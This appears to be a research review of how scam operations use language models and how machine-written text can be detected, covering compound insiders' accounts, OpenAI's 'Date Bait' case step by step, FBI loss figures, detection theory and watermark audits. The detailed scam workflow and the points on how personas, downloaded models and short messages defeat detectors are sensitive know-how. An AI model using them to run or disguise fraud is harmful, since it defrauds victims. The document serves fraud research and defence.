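None of the insiders described a trust-building stage that ran without people, although 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division that the team mapped worked on contacting victims and building trust. The insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than automation. ChatGPT may have made coerced labour more useful, since a worker who speaks only Mandarin can now build a relationship with a victim in Portuguese.

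Gressel and colleagues nonetheless consider full automation inevitable, because they expect models to become cheaper and police raids to make a large workforce a liability. So far there is more evidence of operators moving their workers than replacing them, although an operation that had replaced its workers with software would be harder to find. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), scam activity from Myanmar fell to negligible levels by the end of 2025, after civil conflict disrupted the compounds there, while scam centres grew in southern Cambodia.

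The researchers could reach the 34 insiders only through charities and personal contacts, so the sample was not random. If it had been, the true share of workers using ChatGPT would probably be at least 90%. Workers in the same compound also follow the same orders, so several interviews may describe a single manager's decision. The interviews are convincing evidence of what the workers used ChatGPT for, but they provide little information about scams run from other regions or by people working alone.

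### Accounts that AI companies banned

Reports from the companies that host the models largely match the insiders' accounts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They fitted ChatGPT into their existing methods, mostly using it to translate, write messages and create social media posts. Anthropic found similar use of its Claude models in a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The scammers submitted poorly written English and asked Claude to make it sound like a native speaker's.

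One more inventive network, probably in Cambodia, sent bulk texts inviting Americans to join investment groups on WhatsApp. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen people discussing trades, one presented as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. OpenAI found that the scammers had produced the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. A newcomer who distrusted the expert and asked the other members would still be talking to the scammers.

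### "Date Bait" step by step

In February 2026, OpenAI described a more automated operation, which it named "Date Bait", that ran a fake dating agency called "Klub Romantis". The scam began with paid social media advertisements, written with ChatGPT and aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to the agency's chatbot receptionist, which asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.

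On Telegram, the receptionist's messages came partly from automated software and partly from human workers using ChatGPT. The messages became more romantic and sexually explicit, and the receptionist eventually invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on bonuses and prizes.

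A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions". He might have to buy a VIP card, then support a woman in a competition, then pay a hotel deposit. Finally, in a step they called the "kill", the scammers invented a settlement or verification fee to extract as much money as they could. Once he had paid, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

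Software alone handled the first conversation, a stage at which most people who reply will never pay. This fits Herley's point that scammers lose money on conversations that lead nowhere. But human workers joined in on Telegram before the man had paid anything.

ChatGPT also did much of the office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and produced daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. A few users asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

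The operation's size is much less certain than its methods. OpenAI infers from the scammers' own messages that they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify either figure. The same report also says the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, which is a stronger claim because many targets never pay. Scammers' internal figures can also mislead, because a "kill" value is a forecast rather than a payment and workers with quotas have a reason to exaggerate.

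The report also appears to contain a currency conversion error. OpenAI gives $12,000 as the value of the 20.5 million rupiah demanded from a victim in one letter, but it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

### A second network in Cambodia

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on the Cambodian network that ran several kinds of scam at once. The network probably worked in or near the border city of Poipet, and OpenAI began investigating it after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages again suggested hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI again could not confirm the losses.

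The case supports the insiders' claims about labour. Users of the banned accounts kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some of their conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The users also had ChatGPT create advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and accommodation included, so the network was still recruiting people to chat even though it already used a language model every day.

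### What the providers' reports leave out

Providers choose which cases to publish, and they tend to choose striking ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a network of fake dating apps, describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) included a romance-scam bot among its fraud cases. These reports show that someone has used a model in a certain way, but the number of published cases does not show how common that use is.

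Providers also have to recognise a scam before they can ban anyone. The "Date Bait" scam was easier to recognise because its users uploaded lists of victims with "kill" values. A scammer who only asks for a warmer way to say good morning in Spanish gives the provider almost no evidence of fraud. The banned accounts therefore probably over-represent large, careless operations that used ChatGPT for their paperwork as well as their messages.

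The figures in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) may be distorted in the same way. Over about a month, Meta analysed requests to its own assistant, Meta AI, that a program had flagged as possible cyber misuse. Nearly 92% involved code for exploiting software flaws, while each technique for deceiving people appeared in fewer than 5%. Meta finds this surprising because attackers usually get in by deceiving someone. A likely explanation is that a request for a friendly message, unlike one for attack code, doesn't look suspicious by itself. Meta acknowledges that its results depend on where and how it looks.

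Some requests revealed a deception in progress. One user repeatedly had Meta AI revise fake Meta security alerts, removing the emojis to make them look more professional and adding device and location details to make them more believable. Like the compound workers, this user already had a scam and wanted better wording.

A provider does not see any use of downloaded models. It may also see only part of what a group does with hosted models, because the same group may use different models for different parts of an operation, as OpenAI notes.

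Models also help people avoid fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This ratio does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because one check usually protects one person, while one text message written with ChatGPT can go to thousands of phone numbers.

### What Meta sees on its platforms

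Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sees scammers' accounts whichever AI model they use, but it usually cannot tell whether a model wrote their messages. Meta reports that in 2025 it removed 10.9 million accounts in its campaign against criminal scam syndicates, but this is not a count of AI scams. Meta disabled most of the accounts before they contacted anyone, so it often could not tell what kind of scam they were for.

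Among the accounts it could classify, roughly a third tried to sell something, a third posted gambling content and a quarter promoted investments. Some did more than one of these. Meta also reports that scammers use AI to create personas with coherent life stories and to hold several rounds of believable conversation before sending anything harmful.

The later report, which mainly covers the first half of 2026, describes scammers using AI at every stage of their operations. In one case, Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that filled Facebook groups with AI-generated images and emotional posts about religion, politics or celebrities. The network contacted people who responded, told them they had won a prize and asked for a fee to release it. Many users took the posts for ordinary junk and may never have reported them, so any count of complaints would largely leave out the first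 stage of this scam.

Some of the work doesn't require a language model. Meta also disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, probably to be sold or used later. It found them partly because their Hindi names combined words in ways a native speaker would be very unlikely to. A current language model would probably have avoided this mistake, so the creators may have used a simple script.

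Although scammers use AI widely, Meta concludes that they have not automated the whole process. They still struggle to set up convincing businesses that can receive money, move funds without alarming the victim, and launder the proceeds. Meta had also not seen scammers make extensive use of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it credits platforms' defences with holding scammers back. But insiders without that interest told Gressel and colleagues much the same about the final stage of a scam. Meta's evidence is about a year newer.

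### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, mostly in the United States. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. Its annual report for that year was the first to count AI-related losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

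The table shows how many complaints mentioned AI and what share they made up of each type of crime. The shares are calculated from the FBI's totals. In business email compromise, a fraudster breaks into or imitates a company's email account to redirect a payment.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
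| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
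| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, and $799 million of the $893 million. The shares for investment fraud or romance fraud could therefore be somewhat too low.

The FBI's definition of an AI-related complaint is a bigger problem, because it covers any complaint in which the reported information refers to AI. If a woman sends her savings to a man whose messages all came from ChatGPT, her complaint doesn't count unless it mentions AI, but a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme could count even if people wrote every word the victim read.

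The label also covers voice and video. For investment fraud, the FBI describes both AI-written conversations and fabricated videos of celebrities or executives. The romance category includes calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress" scams. None of the figures covers text fraud alone, and text-only scams probably account for well under the full $19 million in AI-related romance losses.

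Investment fraud may have the highest share partly because its use of AI is easier to notice. A victim who learns that a video of a famous investor was fake has much more reason to mention AI than someone who received fluent, attentive messages for two months.

### Whether AI scams cost victims more

The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may not account for all of this difference, because investment fraud, which tends to cause large losses, makes up 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI but only 41% of losses overall.

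The comparison is more mixed within each type of fraud. In investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $118,000 across all complaints. In romance fraud, it was about $30,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $40,000 across all complaints. People who recognise AI may also differ from other victims. For example, those who lost more may look harder for an explanation.

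People aged 60 and over who mentioned AI in their complaints lost an average of $112,000, but only 1.6% of complaints from this age group mentioned it. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise or report it. We cannot tell which from the FBI's data.

The total amount of investment fraud is better established than the share involving AI. The US Federal Trade Commission, which also collects reports from consumers, put investment-scam losses at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is close to the FBI's figure of $8.6 billion. The two figures cannot be added together because some victims may have reported to both agencies, and both leave out victims who never reported their losses.

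### Machine-written email

Researchers can also test the messages directly instead of relying on what victims noticed. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email-security company Barracuda, ran a detector on unwanted and malicious emails that the company's filters had caught. They used emails from before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often the detector misclassified human writing as machine-written. By April 2025, the detector classified 51% of spam as machine-written, but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

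The difference makes sense because spammers send huge numbers of messages and gain from varying the wording, while a fake request from the boss may need only two plausible sentences. Very short messages also give a detector less text to analyze, so the 14% may be too low.

Only 0.5% of business email compromise complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, far below the 14% that the detector found among messages caught by a filter. The figures are not directly comparable, because the complaints concern frauds that reached a victim, but the gap suggests that many people who receive a machine-written email either do not recognise it as such or see no reason to mention it.

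The 51% figure is for spam email, much of which is unwanted advertising rather than fraud, so it is not the machine-written share of fraudulent email. A detector may also flag a message that a person wrote and a model only polished. The compound insiders described such polishing as one of the main uses of models.

### Why insiders and victims give different pictures

All of the interviewed insiders reported using ChatGPT daily, while 2.2% of victims' complaints to the FBI mention AI. Both figures can be accurate. If every romance scammer used ChatGPT to translate and no victim noticed, all the insiders would report using it and no complaint would mention AI.

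The experiments suggest that most victims would not notice that they were talking to an AI. In the week-long WhatsApp study, only one of 22 participants worked out without help that a partner was an AI. Detection should be even harder when a human scammer uses a model only for translation, because the timing, memory and lapses are the scammer's own.

The populations also differ. The insiders came from compounds in Southeast Asia, while complaints to the FBI include stolen cards, undelivered goods and threats from people the victim already knows. Some of those crimes involve little or no conversation, so the share of all complaints that mention AI could be low even if victims recognised it every time.

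The FBI says the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap does not demonstrate this, because it would also exist if scammers had used no AI in the other cases. The FBI's claim is probably true, however, given what the insiders say.

### How much harm AI has added

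Neither the insiders' reports nor the complaints measure how much more scammers took than they would have without AI. Suppose a compound made $10 million a year with human translators and makes $11 million now that all its workers use ChatGPT. Every worker would report using AI and perhaps 2% of victims would mention it, while AI would have added $1 million, or about 9% of the takings. If ChatGPT had replaced the translators without increasing the takings, the workers and victims would give the same answers, but AI would have added no harm.

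The FBI's figures for earlier years do not show an obvious jump after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew faster in percentage terms in the two years up to ChatGPT's release than in any year since. But the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025, when the insiders say compounds used ChatGPT routinely. Cryptocurrency prices, law enforcement and people's willingness to report fraud can also affect these totals, so the totals are weak evidence for either view. Still, language models are unlikely to have multiplied reported losses several times over by the end of 2025, since the total was only about twice its 2022 level.

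Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing similar scam operations that adopted language models at different times, or by tracking an operation's income before and after a provider banned its accounts. Providers cannot track that income alone, because they usually can't observe a group after banning it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can still see payments to accounts they have linked to the group, and could check whether those payments fell after the ban.

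## How machine-written text can be detected in principle

The estimate that 51% of spam was machine-written came from a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Most detectors score each text and flag it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

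The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

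The probability that a flagged text is machine-written differs from all of these figures because it also depends on how common machine text is. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If half of all essays are machine-written, so are 95% of the essays it flags. If only 1% of all essays are machine-written, that share falls to about 16%. Schnell also warns that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than a probability.

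### Likelihood tests

A language model usually writes words to which it assigns a high probability. The simplest likelihood test uses a model to calculate the probability of each token in a text given the ones before it, and flags the text if the tokens were predictable on average. But people also write predictable text, particularly in technical fields with standard phrases or in a second language. Newer tests therefore compare a text's predictability with that of alternatives.

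DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. One model makes the copies by replacing short phrases, and another calculates the probability of the original and each copy. If that second model generated the passage, most changes lower its probability, because the model had already chosen probable words. Changes to a human-written passage lower its probability less consistently.

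Fast-DetectGPT compares the token at each position in the text with other tokens the model could have chosen there. According to Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), this is about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, which compares the text with altered copies of it.

Binoculars uses two similar language models to account for unusual subjects. A machine-written story about a lighthouse keeper who breeds camels contains improbable words because the prompt specified that subject. Binoculars measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides this by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because the text is no more improbable than a model's own predictions for that subject would be.

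All of these tests need token probabilities. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the tests work best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text. Someone checking a suspicious message seldom knows which model that was, and may have to substitute a downloadable one. The person checking also doesn't have the persona prompt. Slang that was highly probable for a model told to write like a young introvert can look improbable, and therefore human, when the test is run without that instruction.

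### Classifiers, judges and stored outputs

To train a classifier, developers collect texts labelled as human or machine and adjust a program's parameters until it predicts the labels well. The finished classifier needs only the text itself to classify it. However, Sadasivan and colleagues point out that it needs further training on text from each new language model to remain reliable.

A classifier may also learn to recognise newspaper formatting instead of machine writing if all the human texts it trained on came from newspapers and all the machine texts from a chatbot. Kirichenko found an extreme case in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents, where knowing only each document's source typically gave a perfect AUROC of 1. A classifier could score well on such a collection without learning anything general about how models write.

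The easiest method is to ask a language model whether a text is machine-written, with or without a list of features to consider. This requires no training data or token probabilities, but the reason for a verdict is hard to check. Kirichenko had the same models carry out the same tasks under differently worded instructions, then scored the results with a language-model judge and three other methods. Every text was machine-written, yet the change of wording moved the judge's scores in one direction and the other three methods' scores in the opposite direction.

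A provider can detect its model's text without judging style by storing everything the model writes and searching those records for text with a similar meaning, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023. The records would contain users' private conversations, which Sadasivan and colleagues consider a serious privacy concern, and they would cover only that provider's models. The search also works better for essays than for chat, where a match for "Good morning, did you sleep well?" is almost worthless as evidence because so many people write the same thing.

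| Method | What it needs besides the text |
|---|---|
| Likelihood test | Token probabilities, ideally from the model that wrote the text |
| Trained classifier | Labelled human and machine texts like those it will check |
| Model as judge | Access to a capable language model |
| Search of stored outputs | The provider's records of what its model wrote |
| Watermark test | A secret key, and a model that marked the text while writing it |

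### A limit on every detector

Apart from the search and the watermark test, these methods depend on machine text differing from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that the size of this difference limits how well any such detector can work.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much a model's messages differ from people's. It is based on the set of all messages that the model is more likely to write than a person is. TV is the share of the model's messages in that set minus the share of people's messages in it. If 60% of the model's messages and 30% of people's are in the set, TV is 0.3. It is 0 if the model and people write every message equally often, and 1 if they never write the same message.

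No other way of sorting messages produces a larger gap than this list. A detector's true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, whatever the threshold. Adding up the highest possible true positive rates across all false positive rates gives the limit on the area under the curve:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.3 between human and machine text, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. The limit is more severe when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch at most 31% of machine texts, and catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

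The formula gives an upper limit that even an ideal detector may not reach, because two pairs of writers can have the same TV but differ in how strongly individual messages indicate who wrote them. At a TV of 0.3, the ideal detector's AUROC is between 0.65 and 0.755.

### Whether better models are harder to detect

Sadasivan and colleagues expected total variation distance to shrink as models improved. Nobody can measure it directly for real text because there are too many possible messages, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web pages and in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The estimated distance was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2.

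*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and concludes that detection will work only until models match human writing closely enough. It calls convergence with human text "the intended goal of LLM training". That was a fair description of GPT-2, but the further training that turns a model into a helpful assistant can move its style away from most human writing. Kirichenko cites a 2025 finding by Reinhart and colleagues that differences from human writing in grammar and rhetoric persist in larger models and are stronger in those trained to follow instructions.

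Better models are therefore not automatically harder to detect, but their users can make them so. The total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text depends on the model, the prompt and the human writers used for comparison. The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success in the San Diego experiments probably brought its messages closer to those of the students it was imitating.

### Collecting more text

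Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit looks too pessimistic because it often applies to a single text. Someone investigating a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent samples from one source, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, even if single posts are hard to tell apart.

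Suppose 55% of a model's messages and 45% of people's messages contain a certain kind of phrase, and the messages differ in no other way. TV for one message is 0.1. The table shows roughly how well a detector could do by counting these phrases in independent messages.

| Messages | AUROC | Machine accounts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
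| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

The third row also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can be weak. With an AUROC of 0.92, a detector held to a strict limit on false alarms would still miss most of the machines.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. If that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many samples.

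Their experiments support the general argument, but one classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two, which is more than the second passage alone can explain. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives an upper limit on AUROC that, in the simplest case of *n* independent samples, is 1 − (1 − TV)²ⁿ/2. By this formula, a second passage could raise an ideal detector's AUROC from 0.73 to at most about 0.96. The classifier must therefore have missed some of the evidence when it had only one passage.

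### Why a long chat is not hundreds of samples

Messages in a chat are not independent, because each responds to the last, several in a row concern the same subject, and all are written in one persona. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to text divided into topics, where the sentences within each topic are related. A detector needs more sentences when they are related in this way, and how many more depends on how long the topics are and how closely their sentences are related.

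A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when a detector's scores are correlated. Suppose a chat has 200 messages in ten topics of 20, and scores within a topic have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging the scores is then about as informative as having 42 independent messages. If the same correlation runs through the entire chat because one persona wrote it, the 200 messages are only about as informative as five independent ones. Adding more messages would not raise that above five, so a persona that reads as human at first will probably continue to.

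Relations between messages can also provide evidence. For example, a detector could notice the memory lapses of Gressel's WhatsApp agent only by comparing messages. Schnell explains that more text can never make the best possible detector worse, but is not guaranteed to reduce its error to zero.

Ordinary phrases weaken the evidence further. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, revised the theory to allow for sentences that a model writes exactly as a person would, such as "Thank you for your letter". If these make up a share α of the text, the main part of the formula for how much text a detector needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². It needs four times as much text when half of it is human-like and 25 times as much when 80% is. Greetings and questions about lunch probably make this share high in romance-baiting chats. A human scammer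 who writes some of the messages would have a similar effect.

A platform has a better source of independent samples, because it may see one account writing to many people. Those conversations share a persona but differ in subject and in the replies they receive. An individual recipient has only one conversation but can influence it. Schnell proves that, compared with the best fixed list of questions, choosing each question based on earlier answers can increase the distance between human and machine replies and can't reduce it. The strange messages that helped interrogators in San Diego probably increased this distance.

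### People who write like models

Both 2023 papers compare a model's output with human writing in general. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that this comparison hides an important source of error, because a detector usually has to classify a text without information about the writer's normal style.

Garland gives the example of a university where 10% of students write so much like a model that the total variation distance between their essays and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves. Even if it never flags an essay that another student wrote unaided, its false positive rate across the university is at least 7.5%. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written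 essays.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many students write this much like a model. The argument is still useful because it holds even if models do not improve. A dating site might have the same problem with members who are unusually formal and attentive.

Garland suggests comparing a student's work with their earlier writing. This could also help someone who suspects that a machine is imitating a friend, since they may have years of the friend's real messages. It helps little with an invented stranger, who has no earlier writing that anyone can trust.

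### The green-list watermark

A provider can create a difference between human and machine text instead of relying on one that already exists. A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's word choices as the model generates text. The TV limit still applies, but a watermark can raise TV close to 1.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that repeats these steps for every token:

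1. The software converts the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator sorts the model's vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

The lists change with each new token, so readers don't see the same words recurring. Anyone who knows the formula and its secret key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about γ of the time. For a text with *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test score is

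*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is how much that number typically varies by chance. In this example, γ is 0.25 and the watermark makes half of all tokens green.

| Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 48 | 12 | 24 | 4.0 |
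| 200 | 50 | 100 | 8.2 |

The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text ten times as long scores only about three times as high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which they say has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. This example would need 48 tokens to reach the threshold.

Their rate comes from an approximation that understates false positives in short texts. The exact chance that ordinary writing contains at least 24 green tokens out of 48 is about 1 in 6,000, and the chance of at least 10 out of 20 is about 1 in 72. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch 20-token messages would wrongly flag nearly 14,000 of every million human-written ones.

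### Watermarks in short messages

In English, 48 tokens are about 36 words, which is short for an email but long for a chat message. People averaged 5.3 words per message in the Turing Hotel experiment, so a detector would need about seven such messages to reach the threshold. Two or three messages from the wordier models in that experiment might be enough.

Raising the scores of green tokens further would reduce the amount of text needed for detection. In one of Kirchenbauer's examples, 28 of 36 tokens are green and *z* is above 7. However, higher scores make the model pass over the best word more often.

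Predictable words carry little of the watermark, however strong it is. After "Barack", a model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list that word is on. Everyday chat contains many such sequences, so detecting the watermark in a real conversation would probably take more than 48 tokens.

Combining evidence from many messages is more useful for detecting a watermark than for detecting machine style, because a persona can consistently write like a human, while a human who doesn't know the key can't consistently choose green tokens. The main exception is repetition. If "good morning" happens to contain a green token, the messages of someone who writes it every day will seem watermarked, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

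### Google's SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text is the best-known watermark in commercial use. It replaces the green list with a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it, the software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times, and pairs them at random. In each match, the candidate with the higher value from a secret function advances, and the model writes the final winner.

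*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a version in which the secret function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1 in every round, based on a key and the few tokens before it. Software breaks ties at random. To test a text, a detector with the keys recalculates these values for the text's tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

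Three rounds require eight candidates, and each further round doubles the number. The usual setting is 30 rounds, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), and that many rounds would require more than a billion candidates. The software can instead calculate how the tournament would change each token's probability.

The green-list scheme always favours some words over others that the model rated equally. SynthID-Text also does this for any particular key and context, but *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) explains that the effects cancel out across many keys. On average, each word keeps the probability the model gave it.

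In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues reported a live experiment in which Google tested whether users noticed any loss of quality from watermarking Gemini's responses. User feedback on nearly 20 million responses showed no such loss. This is strong evidence that a provider can watermark a popular chatbot without annoying its users, but it doesn't show how often the watermark would identify a short message sent through another app.

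SynthID-Text has the same difficulty with short text. A standard score for it in *TextSeal* (2026) also grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The detector also needs the preceding tokens to recalculate each value. If it uses four, as in Desyatirikov's tests on a downloadable model, it can score only the last three tokens of a seven-token message.

### What providers use in 2026

Anthropic began adding a version of SynthID-Text to its Claude models in August 2026, prompted by new European transparency rules. *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* states that models launched from 2 August support marking from the start and that the company is adding it to older ones. The watermark covers text from supported models in every product, including the service that developers use to build their own software. Gressel's agent ran on an earlier Claude model, but a similar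 agent built on a supported model would now produce marked messages.

The mark shows that Claude processed a text, which a person may have written. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude had tidied it up. Android Authority reports that, according to Anthropic, only the corrections carry the mark when Claude proofreads a text. A lightly corrected text should therefore score low, while a translation by Claude could score as high as a text it wrote itself. This matters for fraud because scam workers use models heavily for translation.

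Anthropic confirmed that the watermark is weaker in factual passages and code, which have fewer interchangeable words. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct.

A watermark is useful to recipients only if someone with the key lets them check for it. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but Desyatirikov could not get access for an audit that ran from September to November. He instead tried to find out from Claude's answers alone whether a model was watermarked. He asked for a random choice between a few words, such as types of fruit, after many different strings of digits, because a watermark should make the model favour particular words after particular strings.

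An established test of this kind found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. Desyatirikov showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text does not mark a token if the same context has occurred before, so a model may add no mark after digits it copies from the prompt.

A redesigned test did find a strong pattern in Fable, but the model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the strings, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to its list of watermarked models. Sonnet 5 had shown no clear pattern in September, but when given the same prompts again, it refused none of them and showed a pattern much like Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed no pattern.

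Each of these tests took thousands of responses to prompts that Desyatirikov had designed. The target of a scam has only the messages they receive and may not know which company's model wrote them. Even with a detection service for Claude, a negative result would not rule out models with a different watermark or none. These include downloaded models, whose users can skip the watermarking step.

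## Tests of detectors on real and altered text

A dating site that could reliably recognise machine-written chat could warn users before anyone asked them for money. Most tests of detectors use articles or essays, but *Inverse Turing Bench* uses conversations. The judge has to pick out the human witness in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests.

### Detecting a model in conversation

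GPTZero, a commercial detector, chose correctly in 89.4% of pairs from the witnesses' messages alone. Two language models used as judges were less accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. The original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these pairs. DetectGPT was right in 46.3%, no better than guessing, but the researchers ran it with a very small language model, so its score is weak evidence of how well likelihood tests can work.

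The table shows how often three of these judges were right when the machine had a persona prompt and when it did not.

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona misled the model judges as well as the people, but GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. GPTZero measures the statistics of word choice, and the persona's slang evidently left enough of a model's usual patterns for it to detect. GPTZero did poorly with ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, picking the person in only 59% of those pairs, while both model judges were right every time. GPTZero seems to recognise modern language models rather than machines in general, which matters little for fraud because scammers use modern models.

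The 89.4% figure overstates how well GPTZero would work in practice, because someone checking a suspicious chat has no matching human transcript to compare it with. Its accuracy fell to 77.4% when it had to label single dialogues. Picking the person from a pair is also close to what AUROC measures, so the result is a poor guide to how many machines GPTZero would catch under a strict limit on false alarms.

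The machines in these transcripts were all much older than the best judges. The judges' training data may have included output from these machines, which would have made the task easier. The test also used only one persona, and the interrogators were trying to expose the machine. A romance-baiting victim is not trying to do that, so their chat may contain less evidence. Longer chats may not help, since none of the best judges became steadily more accurate as the transcripts got longer.

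### Longer text and strict limits on false alarms

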